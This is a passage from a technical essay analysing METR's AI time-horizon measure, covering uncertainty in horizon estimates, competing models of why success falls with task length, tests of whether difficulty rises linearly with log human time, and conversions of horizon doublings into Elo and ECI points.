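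That interval reflects the limited number of tasks and runs. It omits uncertainty about the choice of curve, which can change Opus 4.6's result by a further factor of 1.5, and uncertainty in the human times, which widens horizon intervals by 14% according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). A few tasks can also change the result a lot. When Barry dropped the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done so well on the five RE-Bench tasks among them.

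Comparisons between models are more certain than these intervals suggest. If a suite's tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon is longer, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the growth trend more than any single horizon. METR draws its random samples separately for each model, so readers can't tell from its published intervals how much of the error two models share. An analyst can put an interval on the ratio of two horizons by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks, refitting both models on that sample and recording the ratio.

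## Why success falls with the logarithm of task length

The slope β converts horizons to log-odds, but so far it is only an empirical fit to METR's data. Knowing why success falls with task length would help show whether the slope also applies to longer tasks and other domains. Four explanations give similar curves near 50% success but imply different gains in ability for each doubling of the horizon.

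### A constant risk of failure per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an AI model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. On this view, a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them ruins the whole. A model with a 50% chance of completing one-hour tasks has a 25% chance on two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two such hours in a row. In general,

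probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon h is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Setting the probability to 80% and taking logarithms gives

80% horizon/h = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The formula also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, since halving the risk per minute doubles both.

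Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter per model instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. It found that the two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

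However, success falls more gradually with task length than a single constant risk predicts. A constant risk would make METR's 80% horizons 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizons, but they are usually 4 to 6 times shorter. A logistic curve would need a slope of 1.22 per unit of the natural logarithm of human time to give a ratio of 3.1. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of human time on METR's original tasks, or about 0.87 per unit of natural logarithm.

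The mismatch is larger for people. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours. If their risk of failing stayed constant throughout a task, they would complete only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because of an arithmetic slip), but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average mixes people of different ability.

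### A risk that changes during the task

The Weibull curve, another standard tool for studying survival times, adds a number κ that lets the risk change:

probability of success = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, the risk of failure is constant. When κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so a model that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. When κ is above 1, the risk rises as the task goes on.

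Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), to give up the assumption that the risk is constant. Newer models had a lower risk overall, but κ had hardly changed.

The table compares the curves for a model with the same 50% horizon.

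| Task length | Constant risk | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| h/10 | 93% | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| h/4 | 84% | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 10h | 0.1% | 6% | 9% | 13% |

For tasks between a quarter and four times the horizon length, the Weibull curve stays within 4 percentage points of the logistic curve with METR's shared slope of 0.84. Barry found that the two curves predicted success on unseen tasks about equally well. They differ much more on very short tasks. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although the exact factor depends on the fitted parameters.

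A κ below 1 doesn't show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because it can also arise when the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose that, at every task length, half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. The model would then complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, success would drop from 45% to 20%.

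Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his first essay, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out how large it is. When Zhao simulated data with a constant risk within each task but different risks across tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53. A fitted κ is only a lower limit on the value within a task, so Hamilton's results are compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within each task.

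Some direct evidence suggests that the risk of error at each step rises as a task goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier errors. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

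### A contest between the model and the task

In Ord's explanation, a longer task has more subtasks. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from the idea that a longer task is also more likely to contain a very hard subtask, and that the hardest subtask determines whether the task succeeds.

Suppose that the task gets n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the AI model gets n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if it has the highest number of all. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so

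probability of success = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to human time, a task as long as the horizon has as many numbers as the model, and the formula becomes

probability of success = h/(h + t)

The odds of success are h/t, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the task length, so the log-odds are ln h − ln t. This is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. For example, a model with a four-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a one-hour task.

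Hilton tested the prediction by running METR's code on 14 AI models. Zhao has since fitted ten later models to Time Horizon 1.1 with a slightly different method.

| Slope β | Hilton's fits | Zhao's fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 or more | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (1.13), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.01) | Gemini 3 Pro (1.01) |
| 0.90–0.99 | GPT-4 Turbo (0.95), GPT-3 (0.94), GPT-4 0125 (0.92) | Claude Opus 4.1 (0.95), o3 (0.90) |
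| 0.80–0.89 | o1-preview (0.88), GPT-4o (0.82), GPT-4 0314 (0.81), Claude 3 Opus (0.80), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old (0.80) | Claude Opus 4 (0.87), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (0.87), Claude Opus 4.5 (0.80) |
| 0.70–0.79 | GPT-4 1106 (0.78), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new (0.76), o1 (0.74), GPT-2 (0.71) | GPT-5 (0.79) |
| Below 0.70 | People (0.56) | GPT-5.3-Codex (0.69), GPT-5.2 (0.67), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.61) |

Hilton's 14 slopes average 0.86, and Zhao's ten average 0.82. Zhao's three lowest slopes belong to the models with the longest horizons, for which METR has too few long tasks to fit a slope well. The other slopes are close enough to 1 to make the contest model plausible, but most are below 1.

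Hilton attributes the shortfall to errors in human times. Some tasks recorded as one hour really take 20 minutes and others take three hours. Mixing them makes success fall more slowly with recorded time than with true time. In METR's note, Barry estimates that the standard deviation of the error, in natural logarithms, is 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. With these values for s, the formula for mixed difficulties, 1/√(1 + 0.35s²), reduces a true slope of 1 to about 0.91 for tasks timed once and 0.85 for tasks with only an estimate.

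Errors in human times probably explain only part of the shortfall, because METR reduces them by averaging several attempts for many tasks. The penalty on steep slopes that METR removed in March 2026 probably also lowered Hilton's figures. Tasks that take people equally long differ in how hard they are for AI models. In a comment on Moss's reanalysis, Kwa said that correcting for this variation and the errors in human times would make the slopes steeper. The corrected slope could exceed 1, which the simple contest model doesn't predict.

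The idea for the contest came from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had them play one another. Over the range where extra computing power helped, a tenfold increase added 500 Elo points. That is about 150 points per doubling, or a 70% chance of beating a player with half the computing power.

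Jones rounds this to two-thirds, the exact chance in Paul Christiano's toy model, where each player gets random draws in proportion to its computing power. Jones suggests that each player may have a pool of strategies that grows with computing power, but considers the match a coincidence on the evidence so far. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that playing strength also rises as a power of computing power in Connect Four and Pentago. These results show that the contest model describes some games fairly well, but not that doubling a task's length doubles the number of draws against the AI model.

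Ord objected to Hilton that it would be more natural to assume an AI faces the subtasks one by one, with a chance of failing each. Hilton accepts that AIs also fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one, and points out that the constant-risk model doesn't account for their ability to recover from small errors. A combined model would need more free parameters than METR's noisy data can support.

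The logistic curve can also arise without a contest. If each task has a constant risk of failure per minute, and these risks are exponentially distributed across tasks, with many low risks and few high ones, then the average success rate is h/(h + t), which is Hilton's formula. Zhao shows that other distributions of risk can produce any slope below 1. Ord's mechanism could therefore hold in every task even though his curve doesn't fit the whole suite.

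### Human time that grows exponentially with difficulty

The fourth explanation comes from Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's plot whom Nguyen and Fithian cite. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. If each extra logit of difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, the logarithm of human time rises linearly with difficulty. The model's log-odds of success then fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, whatever causes its failures.

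If each extra logit of difficulty multiplies human time by F, then the slope β is 1/ln F. A slope of 0.84 means that people take about 3.3 times as long for each extra logit, while a slope of 1 means they take about 2.7 times as long. Lewis's explanation doesn't predict the value of F. F, and therefore the slope, could differ between kinds of work.

If METR had timed experts who were three times as fast on every task, every horizon would be a third as long, but the slope of success against the logarithm of task length would stay the same.

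Lewis cites psychological research in which response times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Barry modelled each person's time in METR's data as the task's true length multiplied by a lognormal error, and this fitted reasonably well. However, the fit only shows that the variation between people's times on the same task is multiplicative. Lewis's explanation also requires human time to grow exponentially with task difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian find a range of METR's task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises.

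Other models of response time don't have this property. In the *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), a student's time on a question depends on how far the student's ability is above or below the question's difficulty. A student with a 20% chance of full credit and an equally fast student with an 80% chance have the same predicted times. A question that is far too hard can therefore take as little time as a very easy one. METR avoids part of this problem by counting only successful attempts in its human times, so quick failures don't shorten them.

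### What a doubling is worth under each explanation

Suppose a model's horizon doubles. The table shows how much its log-odds of success on a given task would rise, in Elo points, depending on its chance of success before the doubling.

| Explanation | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 248 | 153 | 125 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 161 | 95 | 75 |
| Contest, β = 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
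| Exponential human time, with a measured β of 0.84 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

Under a constant risk of failure, doubling the horizon raises the chance of success from p to √p, so 50% becomes 71% and 10% becomes 32%. The gain in log-odds depends on the starting point, so no single constant converts doublings into Elo points. The same is true of the Weibull curve. The contest model gives 120 Elo points per doubling at every starting point. Lewis's explanation also gives a single constant, but its size has to be measured.

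The measured slope is the safer choice, because it doesn't require knowing which explanation is right. At 50% success, it gives nearly the same value as the Weibull curve (101 points versus 95). A conversion based on tasks that a model almost always completes or almost always fails is much less certain.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Repeated runs on the same task can help show whether failures come from bad luck or from the task. On tasks as long as a model's horizon, half of all runs succeed. If luck alone decided each run, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, the figure would be 50%.

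At the task length where a single run succeeds half the time, Hilton's contest gives two runs on the same task a 25% chance of both succeeding if the task gets new numbers for every run. If the task keeps its numbers, the chance is 33%, because both runs succeed only when the task's highest number is lower than each run's highest number. If each task instead has a constant risk of failure that differs between tasks, two runs on one task both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. For GPT-5, with its slope of 0.79, that would be 37%.

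Zhao's estimates imply about 44% for GPT-5, which is closer to what a fixed set of solvable tasks would give than any of these versions predicts. Taken at face value, this means the risk rises within a task. Zhao's 95% intervals exclude a constant risk for nine of the ten later models, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Runs that failed for a shared reason, such as the same technical fault, would also make the risk seem to rise.

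Even a reliable result could have another explanation. A ten-hour task may be harder from its first minute than a one-hour task, so success would fall quickly with length even if the risk of failure didn't rise during the task. Results recorded only at the end of a task usually can't separate these explanations.

Zhao therefore tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of simple sums in which each step used the previous answer. The model attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the shorter chains, but in only 573 of 800 on the longer ones. The main cause seemed to be the longer list of numbers in the prompt. The risk of an error at each step also rose along the chain, since the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant risk would give. A second model, gpt-oss-20b,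 also did worse on the early steps of longer chains.

These chains are much simpler than METR's tasks, but the same method could work there. Evaluators could record whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and give models short and long versions of the same task.

Testing Lewis's explanation requires a different experiment, one that varies difficulty while keeping human time the same. Evaluators could compare tasks that take people ten hours because they need a hard insight with tasks that take ten hours because they involve a lot of routine work. If only human time matters, as in the simplest versions of Ord's and Hilton's models, success rates should be about the same on both. If human time matters only because harder tasks usually take longer, success rates should depend on difficulty instead.

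## Checking that difficulty rises in step with log human time

A single conversion constant works only if every doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI models by the same amount. On a graph of difficulty against the logarithm of human time, the tasks would then lie near a straight line. METR's fit can't test this because it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The check requires estimating difficulty from AI models' successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian did this for METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 models.

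### The conversion function

They started from METR's equation with one slope for all AI models and replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve f, whose shape depends on the data:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

The conversion function f turns a task's human time t into its average difficulty for AI models. If METR's assumption held exactly, f would be a straight line when plotted against log human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend or flatten but never turn down. All the AI models share this spline, so a bend reflects the tasks rather than any one model. Barry had already tried splines in his note for METR, but fitted a separate one for each AI model.

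Their other model, an explanatory Rasch model, uses known facts about each task to explain part of its difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect covers whatever similar tasks have in common besides their length, and the task effect covers the rest. Both average zero, and the model estimates how widely they vary at each task length. It also accounts for repeated runs on one task usually ending the same way.

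### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The conversion function is roughly linear over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The table shows the difference for a made-up case. Each doubling of human time adds 0.6 logits of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.1.

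| Rise in horizon | Doublings | Ability needed on a straight line | Ability needed with the flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 seconds | 3.3 | 2.0 logits (346 Elo points) | 2.0 logits (346 Elo points) |
| 3 to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 2.0 logits (346 Elo points) | 0.3 logits (58 Elo points) |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 2.0 logits (346 Elo points) | 2.0 logits (346 Elo points) |

A second graph, which doesn't plot difficulty, gives the same result. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI model's log-odds of success against its release date, with a separate line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines are far apart where human time predicts success well, but the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. At every task length, the improvement from an AI model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon was much smaller than the improvement for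 other jumps in horizon.

GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, falls within the flat stretch. Even if ability rose steadily, horizons would have grown faster while models passed through that stretch.

### How well the bent curve predicts

A flexible curve always fits the data it was built on at least as well as a straight line, so the two should be compared on unseen tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models to four of them, predicted success on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, using several measures and three weightings of the task families. Some measures covered the whole success curve and others only the 50% or 80% horizon. Both of their models beat METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 scores.

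Much of the improvement comes from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the bent curve depends on pooling all 26 models.

For the strongest AI models, the bent and straight curves nearly coincide, because these models complete most tasks in the flat stretch and have horizons well beyond it. The bend therefore matters a good deal when comparing GPT-4 with its immediate successors, but much less when comparing two models with horizons of several hours.

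### Why METR's horizons still track ability

Despite the bend, METR's horizons closely match the abilities from the explanatory Rasch model. After rescaling, those abilities explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's published horizons.

This happens because the two methods turn ability into a horizon differently. With a straight line, the logarithm of the horizon is ability/β, whereas a bent curve requires finding the human time at which f equals ability/β. Assuming a straight line hardly distorts the estimate of an AI model's ability, because that estimate depends on the model's results on every task and most of METR's range lies outside the flat stretch. But converting ability to hours depends only on the part of the curve near that model's horizon. In the made-up case above, an error of 0.1 logits in ability would change the horizon by a full doubling inside the flat stretch,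 but by only a sixth of a doubling outside it.

So METR's uncorrected horizons are better for converting to Elo points or the ECI, because their logarithms behave like abilities. The corrected horizons are better for predicting which tasks an AI model can complete. Nguyen and Fithian argue that an uncorrected figure shouldn't be called a time horizon if f is bent.

### Predicting human time from difficulty

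The same relationship can be used in reverse, to estimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, pooled results on METR's original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified, with 500 real software issues
- MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions
- GDPval, with work tasks from 44 occupations
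- Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges

They fitted the two-parameter model from item response theory without using any human times. About half of the possible pairs of AI model and task had a result. This seems to be enough, since removing half of those results hardly changed how the tasks ranked by difficulty (the rank correlation stayed above 0.97).

Liu and colleagues then fitted a straight line to METR's tasks:

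ln(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, and the fitted line explained 81% of the variation in log human time. The line can convert the difficulty of any task in the other benchmarks into minutes of human time.

For 92.3% of the challenges in Cybench, the predicted time was between half and twice the time taken by the first people to solve the challenge. The estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions were usually too high, and estimates from the logit of each task's success rate were much too low. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the issues into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The predicted times rose from each range to the next and agreed with the annotations better than either alternative.

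The Cybench result is weaker than the 92.3% figure makes it look. The predictions explained only 45% of the variation in solving times, and Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no AI model had solved, because its difficulty estimate would have been unreliable. The test therefore provides little evidence about tasks that current models can't solve, which are the tasks whose solving times evaluators would most like to predict this way.

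Liu and colleagues also estimate that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. This support is only partly independent because, although they estimate abilities from a wider set of benchmarks, they convert those abilities into hours with a line based on METR's human times.

Explaining 81% of the variation also does not establish that the relationship is linear. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and that difficulty rises steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. A straight line would still explain 96% of the variation in difficulty, but its slope would be about a third lower than the true slope outside the flat stretch. Any conversion constant calculated from that slope would be too low by the same proportion.

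One unit of difficulty in *BRIDGE* is worth 3.92 logits on METR's tasks but only 1.10 on GDPval's. The METR figure implies 3.3 logits per doubling of human time, far more than the 0.58 from METR's shared slope of 0.84, which is the right slope for converting horizons. The *BRIDGE* slope is steeper because it is based on a separate difficulty estimate for each task, while METR's averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length. The paper also counted a METR task as solved if the AI model succeeded in at least half its runs, which removes some of the randomness and probably makes the *BRIDGE* slope steeper still.

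### Errors in human times

Some of the scatter around the line comes from errors in the human times. In his note for METR, Barry measured these errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with the times people later took under timed conditions. His standard deviations imply that about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. If errors are independent, the geometric mean of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases.

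These errors make the strongest models' published 50% horizons too long and the published 80% horizons too short. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because a task is more likely to be at the top of the list if its time is an overestimate. An AI model that completes a "20-hour" task which really takes 10 hours gets too much credit, which lengthens its 50% horizon. AI models will fail a task more often than expected if it is recorded as 10 minutes but really takes an hour. At high success rates, these extra failures outweigh the extra successes on tasks with overestimated times, which shortens the 80% horizon.

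To find out how much this matters, Barry added more random error to the human times, refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets for each amount of error, and extended the trend back to zero error. For leading AI models, the correction would lower 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though he could not rule out reductions of 0% to 60% or increases of 0% to 50%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the errors had little effect on 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon is almost the same with the model's own slope (7 hours 38 minutes) as with the shared slope (7 hours 51 minutes).

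A cruder check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't account for the long horizons.

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

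Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they change the slope of the line. Suppose METR's strongest people worked on the hardest tasks, so that five-minute tasks are measured correctly but ten-hour tasks appear to take five hours. An AI model whose horizon rose from five minutes to ten hours would have gained 6.9 doublings, but METR would record only 5.9. The measured slope would be 17% too steep, and the measured doubling time 17% too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

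Random errors in people's times probably don't explain the flat stretch. If the times are equally noisy across tasks, the errors should flatten the whole line, not just one stretch, and Barry found no clear sign that the noise differed between tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian treat the human times as exact, so they can't separate these errors from real differences in difficulty.

### A procedure for checking a set of tasks

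Anyone who has each AI model's result on each task can make the same check before converting horizons.

1. **Fit the difficulties.** Use a Rasch or two-parameter model, and leave human times out of it. Nguyen and Fithian found that fitting difficulties first and the conversion function afterwards predicted success nearly as well as their more complicated models. Leave out tasks that every AI model solved or every model failed, because the results set no limit on how easy or hard they are.
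2. **Plot difficulty against log human time.** Mark which times come from timed attempts and which from estimates. Draw a straight line and a monotone spline through the points.
3. **Check the slope.** Look for stretches where the spline is much flatter or steeper than the line, and compare the two on unseen families of tasks.
4. **Check the scatter.** Nguyen and Fithian compare the slope with a line that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. On that line, human time explains half the variation in difficulty. A flatter slope means that it explains less than half, as happens in some domains outside software.
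5. **Convert only where the line is straight.** If two horizons lie on either side of a flat stretch, compare the AI models' fitted abilities instead.

The direction of the fit in the second step affects the answer. *BRIDGE* fits human time to difficulty, and inverting its line gives 0.85 units of difficulty per doubling of human time. Fitting difficulty to human time with the same data would give 0.69. The lower figure is right if all the scatter comes from real differences in difficulty, and the higher one if it all comes from errors in human times. Since both contribute, the true value is probably in between.

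The check also needs repeating when the tasks change. When METR expanded its original suite into Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested tasks of up to 30 hours and see no reason to assume that the line stays straight beyond that. The tasks METR added in November 2026 include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, so their difficulty may rise at a different rate. The human times for these tasks are also estimates. If they are as noisy as METR's earlier estimates, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of 4 (two doublings), which could easily hide another flat stretch.

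## Calculating how much ability one horizon doubling is worth

If difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, every doubling of a model's time horizon adds the same amount of ability. One doubling is worth about 0.6 logits, or 100 Elo points, on METR's tasks. It is worth 4 to 5 points on the ECI and probably only 20 to 45 points on Arena's leaderboard.

### Logits and Elo points on METR's tasks

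On METR's curve, a model with horizon h has log-odds of β(ln h − ln t) on a task of length t. Doubling h adds ln 2 to ln h, so the log-odds rise by

β ln 2 = 0.693β logits

at every task length. One logit equals 173.7 Elo points, so a doubling is worth 120β Elo points.

| Slope β | Where the slope comes from | Logits per doubling | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Zhao's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.42 | 73 |
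| 0.84 | Barry's fit with one slope for all models | 0.58 | 101 |
| 0.86 | Average of Hilton's 14 fits | 0.60 | 104 |
| 1.00 | Hilton's contest model | 0.69 | 120 |
| 1.13 | Hilton's fit for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.78 | 136 |

METR reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of human time, so one horizon doubling is worth 0.6 × 173.7, or 104 Elo points. Mistaking this for a slope per unit of natural logarithm would give 72. METR also uses this average for benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, because one percentage isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope.

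A single constant also averages over the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises.

This conversion treats a task as the model's opponent. A doubling would be worth more if two models attempted the same tasks and we counted only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. Task difficulty cancels in that comparison, whereas the mix of difficulties among equally long tasks flattens the slope of 0.84. If those difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the slope shrinks to 0.65 of its value on a single task, so a doubling would be worth about 157 Elo points between models instead of 101. With the steeper slope in *BRIDGE*, 3.3 logits per doubling, a doubling would be worth 573 points, though that slope is probably too high.

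### From the Rosetta Stone score to a horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted a direct link between C, the capability score in their Rosetta Stone model, and METR's horizons. They picked about 60% of the models at random, fitted a straight line from C to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the other 40%. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85, higher than for most single benchmarks. Six benchmarks had a higher R² than C, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as C did.

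The formula gives sensible horizons for well-known models. The METR figures for o3 and Grok 4 are the ones tdo listed when GPT-5 came out.

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes |

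The largest error, for GPT-5, is a factor of 1.3, or 0.4 doublings. METR's own figures vary almost as much, since Kwa and colleagues put o3 at 110 minutes rather than 92. Some of these models were probably in the data behind the formula, so the table tests the formula's units more than its predictions.

The horizon doubles when 3.69C rises by ln 2, which takes 0.693/3.69 = 0.19 units of C. One unit equals about 24 ECI points, so a doubling is worth 4.5 ECI points. That conversion fixes the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a C of 1.81, at 130 on the ECI. If the October 2024 version, which has a C of 1.97, were fixed at 130 instead, a unit would equal 29 points and a doubling 5.5. Epoch AI's figure of roughly 5 points lies between the two results.

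The value of a doubling also depends on which variable the fit predicts. Ho and colleagues predicted horizons from C. Predicting C from horizons and inverting the line would give a slope of about 3.69/0.85 = 4.3, which makes a doubling worth 0.16 units, or 3.8 ECI points. This lower value is right if the scatter comes mainly from errors in C, and the higher value from the original fit is right if it comes mainly from errors in the horizons.

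Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. Over a year, the horizon would therefore grow by a factor of

e^(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6

That is 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives about 5 months, but a footnote with the same calculation correctly gives about 4. A doubling time of 5 months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's 95% interval. At the top of the interval, 0.67 units a year, the horizon would double every 3.4 months.

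Small differences in C matter much more when calculating the horizon itself, because adding 0.1 to C lengthens it by 45%. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a C of around 4.4 in October 2028 and give a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a C of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks of 40 hours. A horizon in weeks should therefore come with the number of hours in a week. With a C of 4.5, the round-the-clock figure would be about 17 weeks.

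### ECI points per doubling

Dividing the ECI's growth rate by the horizon's gives another estimate of the ECI points per doubling, which Epoch AI put at 5. At 14 ECI points a year and one doubling every 129 days, a doubling is worth 4.9 points. METR's doubling times since 2024, 109 days on its original suite and 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1, give 4.2 and 3.4 points.

These estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and Ho and colleagues both use METR's horizons. An error in how those horizons grow with ability would affect every estimate, but an error that multiplied them all by the same factor would not, because the number of doublings between models would stay the same.

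Most of the estimates lie between 4 and 5 points, so Epoch AI's figure may be slightly too high. At that rate, a 10-point lead on the ECI means a horizon 4 to 6 times as long. For a single model, error in the ECI can matter more than the choice of constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 5 points per doubling, the interval covers 1.4 doublings, so its top end implies a horizon 2.6 times as long as its bottom end.

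The constant may also change over time. The same analysis found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. With a fixed constant, the two percentages should be equal, but they imply that a doubling became worth 1.36 times as many ECI points (1.9/1.4). Another comparison of the growth rates, with factors of 2.3 for the ECI and 2.1 for the horizon, implies a rise of only 10%. The answer depends on which models the analyst includes and where the trend line bends, so the evidence for a change in 2024 is weak.

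There is a further hint that the value of a horizon doubling has changed since October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI had also about doubled. If horizon growth didn't double too, each horizon doubling is now worth more ECI points. But this evidence covers only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

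### METR's November 2026 update

In their update, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings, or tenfold growth, a year. If ECI rises 14 points a year, each doubling is worth 4.2 points. A doubling would be worth more if ECI growth has doubled since October 2025, because doubling every 3.6 months is only 18% faster than doubling every 129 days.

Besides much longer tasks, METR included work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to this kind of work. Epoch AI similarly notes that the acceleration it found was concentrated in programming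 and mathematics. A constant fitted to checkable tasks may therefore overstate how much a doubling improves a model's chance of success on tasks that need judgement.

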